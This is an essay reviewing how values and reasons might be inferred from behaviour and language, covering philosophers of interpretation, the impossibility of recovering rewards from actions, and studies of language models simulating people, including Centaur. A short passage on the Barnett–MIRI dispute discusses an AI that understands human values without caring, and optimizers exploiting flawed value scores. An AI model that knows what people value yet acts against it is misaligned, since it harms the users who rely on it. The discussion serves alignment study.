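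The philosopher David Lewis extended the problem to desires. In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), Lewis supposes that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, including everything inside his head, and asks how these facts determine what he believes, wants and means. Lewis answers that they do so through the principles of our ordinary theory of persons. One principle is that Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. In Lewis's decision-theoretic version, Karl's action should be the one with the highest expected utility. Another principle is Lewis's version of charity, which says we should represent Karl as believing what he ought to believe and "desiring what he ought to desire".

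Lewis acknowledges that what Karl ought to desire is a matter of opinion. He answers the objection that it is only our opinion by asking, "Better we should go by an opinion we don't hold?" He also allows for differences in upbringing. Karl may have learned to like raw eel, so we should look for basic values that we share with him and that would have led us to roughly his desires if we had held his beliefs.

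Charity is plainly a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. They write the probability of a policy $\pi$, given a reward function $R$, as

$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_{p} P(\pi \mid R, p)\,P(p)$$

where $p$ runs over the possible planners. Before a machine can use this formula, somebody has to supply $P(p)$, the probability that a person plans in each of these ways. Davidson's assumption that people are largely reasonable is a way of supplying it, and so is the assumption of noisy rationality. The rational planner that Shah and colleagues started from is a crude piece of charity in the form of computer code, and without it the inferred rewards were almost worthless. Lewis's charity goes further, because it also restricts $R$, the things a person could sensibly want.

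The formal researchers and the interpretivists therefore both hold that an interpreter has to bring some standard of reasonable conduct to the evidence, but they disagree about what kind of standard it is. Armstrong and Mindermann treat it as an extra assumption that a designer adds to the data. Davidson did not regard charity as optional, and Lewis thought that his own principles largely define what beliefs and desires are. If Lewis is right, someone who describes the dinner guest as always doing what she least wants has misunderstood the word "want". This is a good answer to the strangest accounts of her, but it doesn't help decide whether she is courteous or shy, because both are ordinary traits.

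Lewis would not have been much troubled by the impossibility theorem. He wrote that if anyone proved that all the known constraints allowed two perfect solutions that differ in Karl's beliefs or desires, this would prove that we had not yet found all the constraints. He called this a "credo", admitting that it was a statement of faith. He did accept that often no solution is perfect and that different compromises may be equally good, and he mentioned the confused desires of a compulsive thief. The smoker is a similar case. If we assume he has good reasons for what he does, we will conclude that he wants to smoke, but if we assume he wants what he ought to want, we will conclude that he wants to be healthy. Lewis's principles don't determine which assumption we should give up.

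Critics have found charity both too strict and too loose. Henderson (1987), in *The principle of charity and the problem of irrationality*, worried that it seems to forbid social scientists from finding that people are irrational, even when the evidence is good. He answered that interpreters need charity mainly for a first rough translation. Labinaz objects that the principle doesn't make clear how much rationality to attribute to others. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* objects more seriously that, on one way of applying Lewis's principles, anything Karl did would confirm them. If we may always invent a desire that makes his latest action reasonable, we are back to the greedy planner, with a reward for whatever he does. Charity is therefore useful only if the interpreter limits in advance which desires to accept.

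Those limits depend on who is interpreting. An observer who had never heard of Ramadan might see a healthy man refuse food until sunset every day for a month, and would probably think he was dieting or ill. Both explanations are charitable but wrong. To find the right one, the observer would have to know what a fast is and what it means to the people who keep it, which is what Winch and Taylor said an observer must learn.

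### Asking people about themselves and one another

The simplest way to find out whether the smoker wants to quit is to ask him. Lewis's principle for beliefs supports this. It holds that unless a person has some reason to deceive us or keep a secret, what he can be prompted to say should normally express what he believes. Lewis thought there should be a matching principle for desires, but wrote that he did not quite see how to state it. Part of the difficulty may be that people have more reasons to misstate what they want than what they believe. A patient may tell his doctor he wants to quit because he knows the doctor hopes to hear it. People can also be sincerely wrong about themselves.

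A machine can treat what people say they want as one more piece of evidence. Suppose that 90% of smokers who want to quit tell their doctor so, and that 30% of those who don't want to quit say the same. If the machine first thought the chances were even, hearing that a smoker had told his doctor he wants to quit would raise the probability that he does to 75%. But to measure the 30% figure, researchers need a group of smokers they already know don't want to quit. They could look for smokers who say one thing to a doctor and another to a friend, or who have never tried to quit, but then they are assuming that people tell their friends the truth, or that people who want to quit will try.

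People's judgments of one another are another possible source. Armstrong and Mindermann suggested using the fact that people call each other irrational and often agree about it. If a hundred observers say that Alice gave in to temptation, a machine could take this as evidence about which of her choices were mistakes, and learn from many such cases what people generally count as a mistake. The known goals in Shah and colleagues' experiment would have to come from a similar source for real people. The researchers could look up the goals of their simulated characters, but somebody would have to say, for example, that a real chess player is trying to win.

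This may be the most promising addition, because it uses the same knowledge that lets people understand each other. But it gives the machine people's opinions about values, which may be wrong even when everyone agrees. People also don't always agree, even in a case about lunch. In Evans and colleagues' last experiment, nearly half of the participants did not conclude that the person preferred the cafe.

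It also matters whose opinion the machine uses. A stranger who learned that a man smokes nine times out of ten would probably say that he likes smoking. His wife, who has seen him throw away three full packets in a month, may say that he wants to stop. Giving her opinion more weight assumes that people who know a man well are better judges of what he values. That is probably true, but she also wants him to stop, which may bias her judgment.

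## Does training on language teach a model people's reasons?

If a smoker's wife and a stranger disagree about what he wants, a language model could learn something from their argument, but a program that had only a record of the cigarettes he smoked could not. The language model's training text is full of such arguments. In advice columns, court judgments, novels and online quarrels, people explain why they did something, ask others why, and reject the answers they get. After "I only read your diary because I was worried about you", the next line is often something like "Then you should have asked me". To predict that line well, a model has to learn something about what counts as a good excuse.

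A shop's records show only that a customer returned a coat. If the customer writes "I took it back because my sister has the same one", the message gives a reason for the return, and someone who replies "She lives in Canada, who would notice?" is disputing whether it is a good one. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof applies to writing too, but text also contains many of the assumptions that a designer would otherwise have to supply. When a man apologizes for insulting his brother in midnight messages and his brother answers "I know you didn't mean it", both treat the apology as a better guide to the man's values than the insults.

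### Meaning as use

The strongest support for learning from text comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work, which readers often sum up as "meaning is use". Marie McGinn, in *Recognizing the Ground that Lies before us as Ground*, quotes his remark that every sign by itself seems dead, but "in use it is alive". On this view, someone who understands the word "courteous" can use it as other speakers do, which includes applying it to the right people, accepting correction, and seeing that "courteous but cold" makes sense. They need not have any particular picture or feeling in mind.

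This suggests a reply to interpretivists such as Taylor and Winch, who held that the meaning of an action lies in public practices and rules. If the words that belong to those practices get their meaning from their use, and a model has learned that use from an enormous record, the model seems to miss nothing. Even Winch's point about Chinese word statistics seems weaker against a model that can answer a question in Chinese and explain why a remark was insulting.

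One difficulty is that Wittgenstein's "use" includes more than words. In his best-known example, a builder calls out "Slab!" and his assistant brings him one. A text may include the call and describe what the assistant does, but it can't include the slab itself. This matters less for the words at issue here, because people promise, insult, thank and excuse each other largely by talking.

According to McGinn, the philosopher John McDowell denies that the correct use of a word in a new case depends on how members of the community are inclined to respond. McDowell's *Wittgenstein on Following a Rule* (1984) starts from the natural thought that learning a word's meaning commits a speaker to judging and speaking in certain ways from then on. A predictive model learns what people are inclined to say, which may differ from what they are committed to. Suppose everyone in a town calls it courteous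 to let men speak first at meetings, until a woman objects that it was never courteous, just a habit of deferring to men. A model might predict the objection, and even the others' answers, but its predictions would not settle whether she was right.

### McDowell's outsider

"Courteous" and "cruel" are thick concepts, which describe and evaluate at once. In 1981 McDowell used such concepts to argue against non-cognitivism, the view that moral judgments express attitudes rather than state facts. Many non-cognitivists split a thick concept into a description and an attitude. Allan Gibbard imagined a tribe, the Kumi, who glory in killing an outsider in the face of danger and call such an act *gopa*. A visitor could predict when the Kumi will say "gopa" without seeing anything glorious in killing.

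McDowell doubted that every thick concept comes apart so neatly. Blomberg (2007), in *Disentangling The Thick Concept Argument*, reconstructs his argument in four premises:

- People use some thick concepts to make genuine judgments, which can be right or wrong.
- If non-cognitivism is true, each of these concepts picks out a feature of the natural world that is there whatever anyone values.
- If a concept picks out such a feature, an outsider who makes no attempt to understand why the community cares about it could in principle learn to apply the concept to new cases.
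- There is at least one of these concepts that such an outsider could not learn to apply.

If all four are true, non-cognitivism is false. McDowell thought the outsider would have to try to make sense of the community's admiration for, say, courage, but would not have to share it. A machine might meet this weaker condition.

Croom (2010) defends the argument with an example in *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Considerations*. Suppose an outsider has decided that "courageous" means showing strength and determination in a conflict. A man who slaps every crying baby in a hospital room so that he can read in peace fits this description, but nobody would call him courageous. The outsider could add that the act must not be foolish or degrading, but the outsider would then be using evaluations to say what the word describes.

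R. M. Hare, a leading non-cognitivist, imagined a "hard-bitten" person who recognizes the qualities that others call kind but does not value them. Hare thought this person could still predict that others would call someone kind if that person had very similar qualities. Blomberg thinks Hare missed the point by assuming that kind acts resemble each other in some way that an outsider can see. McDowell accepted that two acts cannot differ in kindness unless they also differ in some other respect. But he thought that kind acts might have nothing in common that anyone could state without using a word like "kind". For example, it may be kind to tell one friend that his novel is bad and kind to keep quiet with another.

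Philosophers call this possibility shapelessness. Väyrynen, in *Shapelessness in Context*, finds no direct argument for it in the literature and argues that it would not be unique to values, since "pain" and "belief" may be shapeless too. He also points out that a concept is not shapeless merely because the pattern behind it is too complex for people to think or put into words. A model with billions of adjustable numbers might therefore capture a pattern that no philosopher could write down.

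### Would a model that uses "cruel" correctly prove McDowell wrong?

Suppose a model judges that muting your microphone before you sneeze on a video call is courteous, and that signing a widow up for reminders of her late husband's birthday is cruel. Suppose it also judges thousands of other new cases correctly, even when someone rewords them.

On one reading, the model shows that Hare was right. It was built to predict words, and we need not suppose that it admires courtesy or pities the widow. If it can still apply the words correctly, then an outsider can learn to apply them, and McDowell's fourth premise looks false. Blomberg objects that this premise rests on a contestable intuition about a thought experiment, and a language model may be the closest anyone has come to carrying out that experiment.

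On the other reading, the model is not an outsider, because insiders wrote its training text and included many explanations of why things are cruel, such as "she had only just buried him" or "he was laughing at someone who couldn't answer back". A model that learned to apply "cruel" from these explanations may have made sense of the community's concerns, which is what McDowell said an outsider must do. He never required anyone to share those concerns, so the model's success would support his view.

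The second reading seems better for ordinary language models, because nothing in their training separates the description of an act from what people thought of it. A system closer to McDowell's outsider would be trained from scratch on descriptions without any evaluative words, each marked "cruel" or "not cruel". If it handled new kinds of cruelty as well as a language model does, that would count strongly against McDowell's view. If it failed, Hare could reasonably say that it needed more examples. But the second reading also assumes that the language model has learned the concerns behind the word "cruel". It might have learned only which phrases tend to appear near the word, and we can't tell which it learned from its correct answers alone.

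### Excuses, alibis and good manners

People do not always write down their real reasons. An employer who rejects an applicant because she is 58 will probably write to her that another candidate's experience was a closer match. Training on that letter makes a model more likely to produce the sentence about experience, so the model learns a rationale, a plausible stated reason that may have had nothing to do with the decision. People who write sincerely can also be wrong about their reasons. Davidson's poisoner believes he acted out of mercy and would say so in his diary.

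Text is also an uneven sample of people's reasons. People explain themselves mostly when someone might object, so they write far more about why they left a marriage than about why they said good morning to a neighbor. They also seldom admit under their own names that they acted out of envy.

However, people also write about each other's excuses. A former colleague may complain on an anonymous forum that the firm never hires anyone over fifty, and novelists often tell readers what a character is hiding. A model trained on all of this could learn that "a closer match" in a rejection letter sometimes means "too old", which it could not learn from rejection letters alone. But cynical explanations are as easy to write as flattering ones, and a model that always suspected the employer would sometimes be wrong, even though it would sound perceptive.

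### Does understanding need a reader with a history?

Some writers object that even perfectly honest text would not be enough, because a reader still has to interpret it. They draw on hermeneutics, especially the work of the German philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer, who held that readers always bring expectations from their own time and language and revise them as they read. The computer scientist Behrooz Razeghi has published two papers that apply this idea to AI.

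*Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) argues that a principle such as "be helpful" or "avoid harm" does not settle how it should be applied. It relies on a study by Maarten Buyl and colleagues, who sorted the comparisons used in alignment training into cases where the relevant principles agree, where they conflict, and where none of them decides the matter. A large share fell into the last two groups, where the rater must use further judgment. For example, a rater who prefers a blunt verdict on a user's poem to a gentle one may have put honesty above kindness, or may have thought honesty was the kinder course.

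Razeghi adds that an audit can miss these judgments if it uses a fixed set of answers that the model did not write. If each answer gets a score from 0 (fine) to 1 (bad), a standard bound on the error is

$$|R_{\text{model}} - R_{\text{audit}}| \le \mathrm{TV}$$

where the two $R$s are the average scores of the model's own answers and of the audit's answers. $\mathrm{TV}$, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and the audit give to any set of answers. Suppose a model replies to 30% of requests with a clarifying question, the audit contains no such questions, and the two otherwise have the same mix of answers. The distance is then 0.3. If all of the model's questions are bad and the rest of its answers are fine, the audit will report a score of 0 when the true score is 0.3.

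This warning about preference data is useful, but it applies to human raters as much as to machines, so it does not show that a model cannot interpret. Razeghi goes further in a later paper, *Human–AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI* (2026). He reserves the word "understanding" for people who live in a particular historical and linguistic tradition and can answer for their readings. In his view, a language model produces only a candidate reading, which a person must then check, revise or reject. He proposes judging the whole exchange between person and machine by whether it preserves ambiguity, offers more than one defensible reading and lets readers trace each claim to a passage. A summary of a court case that left out the dissenting opinion would do badly by this standard, even if every sentence in it were true.

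The paper reports no experiments, and its denial that models understand is largely a choice about how to use the word "understand". Anyone who thinks that meaning is use will ask what a model gets wrong because it has no history. Razeghi argues more convincingly that judges are responsible for their readings. A judge who misreads a statute has to give reasons, and a higher court may overturn the decision. This is a good reason to leave the final reading to a person, but it does not show that the person's reading will be more accurate than the model's.

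*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares a model to a judge who must extend past cases to a new one. When several rules fit the precedents equally well, the judge chooses among them by appealing to principles such as justice. Caputo thinks that models already interpret language and decide cases in much this way. He and Razeghi agree that past examples do not settle every new case, but disagree about whether a machine can supply what those examples leave out.

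### The qualitative researchers' statement

*We Reject the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Reflexive Qualitative Research* (Jowsey, Braun and colleagues, 2025) states a firmer position on behalf of 419 qualitative researchers from 32 countries. It concerns methods such as reflexive thematic analysis, in which a researcher develops themes from interviews or other material and treats her own background and assumptions as part of the analysis. The signatories argue that generative AI cannot make meaning, that qualitative research should remain human work, and that the technology does too much harm to the environment and to the workers who filter out toxic content. In a passage quoted by Glessmer (2026), who welcomed the statement, they concede that the last objection is more ethical than methodological but say that the three are connected.

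Teixeira, Tschopp and Jobin (2025), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Qualitative Research Methods*, also oppose the technology, but for more practical reasons. They object that it is opaque, poorly documented and makes errors, and they conclude that the benefits do not justify the risks.

The argument that only humans can do this work is partly true by definition. If a method consists of a researcher examining her own part in an interpretation, a machine cannot do it for her. But that doesn't show that a machine would get the interviewees' reasons wrong. The claim that AI cannot make meaning comes closer to showing this, and it has drawn the most criticism.

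In *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?*, De Paoli (2025) calls this claim metaphysical. He follows Alan Turing, who replaced the question of whether machines can think with a practical test, and asks whether a system can produce an analysis close enough to a human analyst's. Jowsey and colleagues had already tried Microsoft's Copilot on five datasets, with poor results. One dataset came from a study of 21 practitioners and 12 parents with traits of borderline personality disorder. Copilot found themes only for the parents. It made up seven of its eight quotations and altered the other.

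De Paoli thought the test was badly designed, because the researchers had given Copilot a whole set of interviews and asked for every stage of the analysis in one prompt. He repeated it on the same interviews with OpenAI's GPT-4o, one interview and one stage at a time. The model produced eight themes for the parents and six for the practitioners. De Paoli matched nine of the eleven original themes he listed, and one of the missing two, about trauma, appeared when he analyzed both groups together. The original researchers had also chosen twenty of the model's 273 quotations.

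This is good evidence that the Copilot result was due partly to how the researchers used Copilot, but weaker evidence that GPT-4o interpreted the interviews well. De Paoli matched the themes himself, mainly from their titles, and some matches are loose, such as "Lack of insight" with "Professional Support Challenges". The original study had also been public since 2020, so GPT-4o's training data may have included its conclusions.

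*Qualitative researchers' AI rejection is based on identity, not reason* (Goh, 2026) describes a study of 371 transcripts of schoolchildren's discussions, in which an AI system agreed with expert analysts 96% of the time about the children's reasoning. In one case, the system counted a child's personal anecdote as evidence for an argument, and the analysts, who had dismissed it, had to reconsider what they meant by reasoning. Goh, who runs a company that sells AI for qualitative research, concludes that AI can provoke reflexivity without being reflexive itself. Reflexive researchers, however, don't judge an analysis by how well coders agree. The anecdote is more interesting than the agreement rate, but a program that counted every anecdote as evidence would also have classified it correctly.

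Other replies are more moderate. Friese, Nguyen-Trung and colleagues warn in *Beyond Binary Positions* (2026) that rejecting AI entirely could cut qualitative research off from developments elsewhere, and they favor critical and ethically responsible use. Greenhalgh shares the signatories' main concerns in *Reflexive Qualitative Research and Generative AI*, but thinks they justify limiting AI-led analysis rather than banning all use of AI. A researcher can accept either position and still doubt that the model understands anyone, because she can check its suggestions against the interviews herself.

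### Knowing what people value and caring about it

A model could understand people's reasons perfectly and still not act on them. This possibility is central to a dispute about the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic. Matthew Barnett started the dispute in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). In an older essay by MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, someone wishes for his mother to be farther from the center of a burning building, and a genie throws her out. The wish left out most of what he cared about, including that she should land unhurt.

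Barnett argued that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, was evidence that this problem was easier than MIRI had suggested. It usually did what people meant, and when asked, it could tell good outcomes from bad ones nearly as well as an average person. He distinguished this from understanding human values, because a machine that understood them might still lie or say nothing. GPT-4 gave its judgments openly, so developers could soon use such a model's answers as a value function, a rule that scores any outcome. Barnett did not claim that GPT-4 cared about those values.

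By Barnett's summary, which he admits is rough, MIRI replied that the hard part had always been getting an AI to care. Its 2017 research agenda gave the example that people who learn that natural selection "intended" sex to be pleasurable for the sake of reproduction don't give up contraceptives as a result. Barnett agreed that MIRI had always expected this difficulty, but he quoted older writings to show that it had also expected specifying values to be hard. In 2016, for example, MIRI's Nate Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task".

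Barnett seems right that a machine can now do something that once looked very hard. But a model's answers about what is good are partly predictions of what people would approve of, so they can include the same rationales and good manners as its training text. Some of his critics replied that a powerful system needs a more exact statement of values than a weak one does. A system that searches millions of plans for the highest score may find one that scores well only because the model misjudged it.

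The comparison with contraception is also imperfect. Developers can train a model directly to act as people intend, whereas natural selection had no intentions for humans to learn. This training may make the model care about what people intend, in whatever sense a machine can, or it may only make the model act as if it cared in situations like those in its training.

The reply to Barnett assumes, with Hare, that a hard-bitten person can know what others call kind and be indifferent to it. McDowell's *Virtue and Reason* (1979) instead describes kindness as a reliable sensitivity to what a situation requires. McDowell counts this sensitivity as knowledge, and what the kind person knows is also their reason for acting. On this account, someone who is not moved at all does not see the situation quite as the kind person does. A swindler who befriends lonely widowers may not see it that way, but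 he could still answer every question about what kindness requires, and his victims would notice nothing wrong until he asked them for money.

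## How well do current models predict people, and what do they rely on?

Researchers have found that language models are often good at predicting how a large group will respond on average, but much worse at predicting what one particular person will say. Predicting people well doesn't require caring about them, since a swindler can do it just to get their money.

### Groups

A health agency that wants to know which of two vaccination messages is more persuasive would normally show each message to several hundred people and compare their answers. In a study published in *Nature* in 2026, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues used GPT-4 in place of the people. They collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative American samples, with 119,330 participants and 469 measured effects. For each experiment, they gave the model a description of an imaginary American, a message and the survey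 question, and asked how that person would answer. The predicted effect was the difference between the average answers to the two messages.

GPT-4's predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues on a slightly different set of effects, reported a correlation of 0.85. The correlation stayed high for experiments that had not been published or posted online when GPT-4's training data ended, so the model was not just remembering results.

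However, predictions can correlate highly with real results and still be wrong. If three messages shift opinion by 1, 2 and 3 points and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is perfect even though every prediction is double the true figure. According to the economist Steve Bickley, GPT-4 made roughly this error, estimating effects at around twice their real size. The agency could use such a model to choose the better message, but not to decide whether either message was worth the cost of printing. Halving the predictions would correct them if the exaggeration were always twofold, but researchers have to ask some real people to find out how large it is for a new kind of question. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) note in *This human study did not involve human subjects* that researchers have little guidance on when simulated participants support valid conclusions about human behavior.

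Ashokkumar's team also tested the model on 606 effects from 15 megastudies, in which researchers try many treatments at once, such as twenty text messages meant to get people to the gym. The correlations were lower, possibly because the treatments in a megastudy are often similar and therefore harder to rank. They were still about as high as those for pooled expert forecasts.

*The AI interviewer* describes a project in which Cui and colleagues used GPT-4 to repeat 154 psychology experiments. The simulations reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions. For example, a main effect might be that a reminder gets more people to pay a bill on time, and an interaction might be that the reminder works on people who forgot the bill but not on people who can't afford it. We learn more from the interaction about why people pay late, so the 47% figure is more worrying for anyone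 who wants a model of reasons. But interactions are harder to establish in experiments on real people, so some of the ones GPT-4 didn't reproduce may not be real.

Accuracy also depends on the subject and on who the people are. *Simulating Public Opinion* mentions a test in which GPT-4 predicted the outcomes of field experiments with about 78% accuracy, but did worse on studies of gender and on studies outside the West. Bickley reports that the model in the *Nature* study was somewhat more accurate for white and Republican samples. Training models further on individual people's responses in past experiments can improve simulations, as Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*.

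### Individuals

A model can be right about a group and know almost nothing about its members. If 60% of a town supports a new bridge, a program that answers "yes" for every resident will be right 60% of the time, but it cannot tell a supporter from an opponent. Random errors about individuals also cancel out in an average. Suppose a model simulates $n$ people, its answers all share an error $b$, and each answer also has its own random error of typical size $s$. The typical error in the average is then

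$$\sqrt{b^2 + \frac{s^2}{n}}$$

On a scale from 1 to 7, a model whose errors are random and not shared across people might miss each person's answer by 1.5 points and still get the average of 1,000 people right to within about 0.05. That is accurate enough for a poll, but of little use to an assistant that has to predict one person's answer. A shared error, such as a tendency to exaggerate effects, does not shrink as the model simulates more people.

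To simulate real individuals, Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each and gave each transcript to a language model, which then answered questions as that person. *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction of human social media reactions* reports that Park's simulations predicted people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. The people repeated about 81% of their answers, so the simulations matched about 69% of them.

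Park's team also tested simulations that had only demographic facts about each person, such as age, race and political leaning, and these scored about 71% on the same measure. A model could therefore reach most of the accuracy without the interview, though the interview still added a good deal. People talk about their reasons in a two-hour interview, so the model may have used those reasons, or it may only have picked up opinions that carried over to the survey.

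*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports less encouraging results. It compares people with their "digital twins", language models given each person's answers to several hundred earlier questions. Across 19 preregistered studies, the average correlation between a twin's answers and the person's was only about 0.2, which accounts for about 4% of the differences between people. The twins were too close to stereotypes of their groups, too similar to one another, and more rational than the people they copied. If the smoker's twin turned down cigarettes, it would predict his behavior badly, though it might be closer to what he wants for himself. Gupta's *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (September 2026) reported that digital twins still did not replicate the views of the individuals they were modeled on.

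The two results conflict less than they seem to. Park's headline figure counts matching answers, so a model gets credit for guessing what most people say. A correlation across people gives no credit for that, because it measures only how well the model predicts the differences between them. Learning a particular person's values requires knowing how she differs from others. For example, an assistant that books holidays women of 70 usually enjoy will please many of them, but it may book a cruise for a woman who gets seasick.

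### Centaur

A model called Centaur predicts a person's next choice in an experiment from what they have done so far, rather than from a description of them. Binz, Akata and colleagues describe it in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025). They built it from Psych-101, a dataset of 160 psychological experiments with 60,092 participants and more than 10 million choices, and rewrote every experiment as text. In one, the participant chooses repeatedly between two slot machines, and the transcript records which key "you" press and how many points you get.

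The researchers started with Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, and kept its existing parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) fixed. They added new parameters, 0.15% as many as the original model had, and trained only those. They scored the model during training only on its predictions of human choices, not the rest of the text. Training took about five days on a single processor.

The team held back 10% of the participants for testing. They scored each model by its negative log-likelihood,

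$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the choice the person actually made. Lower scores are better. An NLL of 0.44 corresponds to a typical probability of $e^{-0.44}$, or 64%. The table converts the scores in this way. "Cognitive model" means a model that psychologists had designed for that kind of task.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Cognitive model |
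|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| New cover story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Three options instead of two | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning | 19% | 15% | none available |

With new people, Centaur beat the cognitive models in all but one of the experiments where the team could compare them. The other rows report tests of how far this success extends. In the original version of the cover-story experiment, participants chose spaceships that took them to planets with treasure, and the new version used magic carpets instead. The experiment with three options, Maggie's farm, extended a two-option task. The logic problems came from a law school admission test, and Psych-101 contained no studies of logical reasoning.

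Some of these tests are harder than others. Psych-101 already included tasks with two options and tasks with more than three, so a task with three was not very different. The carpet experiment had the same structure as the spaceship one, so a model that ignored the story would also have passed. The logic problems were less like the training data. Centaur improved on Llama there, but it was not compared with a psychological theory.

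The team also had Centaur play by itself, feeding its own choices back to it, which they considered a much stronger test. In a slot machine game, it earned about 54 points on average, and people earned about 53. In another experiment, players predicted the moves of humans or artificial players in economic games. Centaur predicted correctly 64% of the time for humans and 35% of the time for artificial players. People had also been more accurate at predicting humans.

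### What do its predictions rest on?

If Centaur predicts a choice because it has grasped what the participant was trying to do, it should need to know what the task was. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, took that information away. They used the four tasks on which Centaur had done best. In one of them, people learn which trees grow well in which of two gardens. The researchers altered the text in three ways:

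- They removed the instructions but kept the record of each round, such as the tree's leafiness, the key pressed and the points won.
- They replaced the instructions with a false one, which told the model always to choose J.
- They removed everything except the sequence of keys the participant had pressed.

Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks when it was given no instructions and when it was given the false instruction. When it was given only the key presses, it beat them on two of the four. Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur does not truly understand the instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

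Centaur did significantly worse in every altered condition than with the original text. With no instructions or with the false instruction, it beat the ordinary Llama model on only two of the four tasks.

Removing the instructions is also a weaker test than it looks, because after reading twenty rounds about trees and points, most people could work out what the participant was supposed to do. The false instruction to always press J is an even weaker test, because the record after it shows the participant pressing other keys too. A sensible reader would conclude that the participant was not following the instruction and would stop predicting J every time.

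The result with only key presses is harder to explain away. Nobody can tell from a string of letters that someone is planting trees, so Centaur must have been using habits such as repeating a key or switching after a few presses. These habits are real, and a forecaster is right to use them. But a participant who tends to alternate keys does not value alternation, and a program that inferred his values from his choices could easily conclude that he does. Such habits were also enough to beat two of the cognitive models, which reflects poorly on those models.

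Centaur's special training may not be needed for a good fit either. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) tested other language models on the spaceship task. They did not train these models on the task, and gave them only information about its structure. The models fitted people's behavior about as well as Centaur had, and in some cases the difference was not statistically significant. Da Pelo and colleagues warn against inferring that a system uses the same mechanism as a person just because their behavior matches.

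In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) tested people and language models on a new game with four buttons. One button lights up red 90% of the time, and the other three do so half the time. The player gets between two and fifteen presses, with some buttons covered each round, and then has to name the button that favors red. Guessing succeeds 25% of the time, and the best strategy succeeds 67.8% of the time. The 46 people who finished all their games averaged about 61%. Centaur scored near chance, no better than comparable Llama models.

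In this game Centaur had to play on its own, whereas in most of its earlier tests it had predicted a person's next move from their previous ones. A model could be good at predicting moves and bad at playing. But Binz and colleagues had offered Centaur's ability to play alone as evidence that it behaves like a person, and in this game it did not. Its success at other games of chance evidently did not carry over.

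Models that reason at length before answering came close to the human success rate, but they played differently. Guiomar and colleagues measured how far players fell short of the best strategy, and how much of that shortfall came from trying unhelpful buttons and how much from drawing the wrong conclusion at the end.

| Players | Lost by trying unhelpful buttons | Lost by drawing the wrong conclusion |
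|---|---|---|
| People | 1.5 points | 5.8 points |
| Reasoning models, on average | 5.1 points | 2.9 points |

The models won about as often as people did, but they were worse at deciding what to look at and better at working out what they had seen.

### Objections from psychologists

Some psychologists think that Centaur would explain little even if it passed every test. Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, value the dataset but object that the model has not faced severe tests and has none of the basic limits of the human mind, such as most people's inability to repeat back more than about seven digits. They report that Centaur behaves in wildly implausible ways when someone makes simple changes to an experiment or gives the model absurd instructions. They add that successful prediction does not imply successful explanation, as Watts said of sociologists'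 models.

In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) call Centaur a step toward a model of behavior without cognition. They compare it with Soar and ACT-R, two older computer models of the mind with explicit mechanisms for things like memory and learning. A serious theory of this kind could not describe people whose memories get easier to recall as time passes, or who remember long lists better than short ones. Orr and colleagues believe Centaur could reproduce the behavior of such people as well as it reproduces that of real people, because it can probably fit any data with some statistical regularity.

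This objection applies more to the way Centaur was trained than to the finished model. The same training on different data would have produced a model of different people. But the trained model makes definite predictions that can be wrong, and its poor results with the artificial players suggest that it does not predict every kind of behavior equally well. Orr and colleagues make a stronger point when they say that Centaur proposes no mechanism. A prediction that someone will forget a long list, for example, does not explain why long lists are hard to remember.

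### From prediction to explanation and back

Binz and colleagues presented Centaur as a tool for finding a theory of the mind, not as a theory itself. They tried it on an experiment in which people chose between two products. Four experts had rated each product, and the participants knew each expert's reliability, which ranged from 60% to 90%.

The researchers first asked another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to explain the participants' choices. It suggested that people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. The researchers turned this into a formal rule and compared it with other models by the Akaike information criterion,

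$$\text{AIC} = 2k - 2\ln L$$

where $L$ is the probability that the model gives to all the observed choices and $k$ is the number of parameters the researchers had to fit. Lower is better, and the first term penalizes a model for being complicated. The rule scored 181.7, which was better than the three strategies that the experiment's original authors had considered. But Centaur scored 72.5, so the rule was missing something that a model could predict.

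They then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule did not. In one, the 90% and 60% experts liked product A, while the 80%, 70% and 60% experts liked product B. The rule predicted B, which had three positive ratings to A's two, but the participant chose A. In all of these cases, people sided with a more reliable expert against the majority. So the researchers replaced the strict order of the rule with a weighted average of its two parts. The new rule, which anyone can read, scored 71.7, about the same as Centaur.

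This is a good answer to the objection that Centaur can't lead to an explanation. The researchers used Centaur to find where their own explanation was wrong, and it didn't have to supply the right one or understand anything for that to work. But if some of Centaur's accuracy comes from habits such as alternating keys, researchers who try to match it may end up explaining those habits. The new rule also still only describes choices. It fits both someone who thinks "the best expert liked this one" and someone who just has a feeling about product A, and the score can't distinguish between them.

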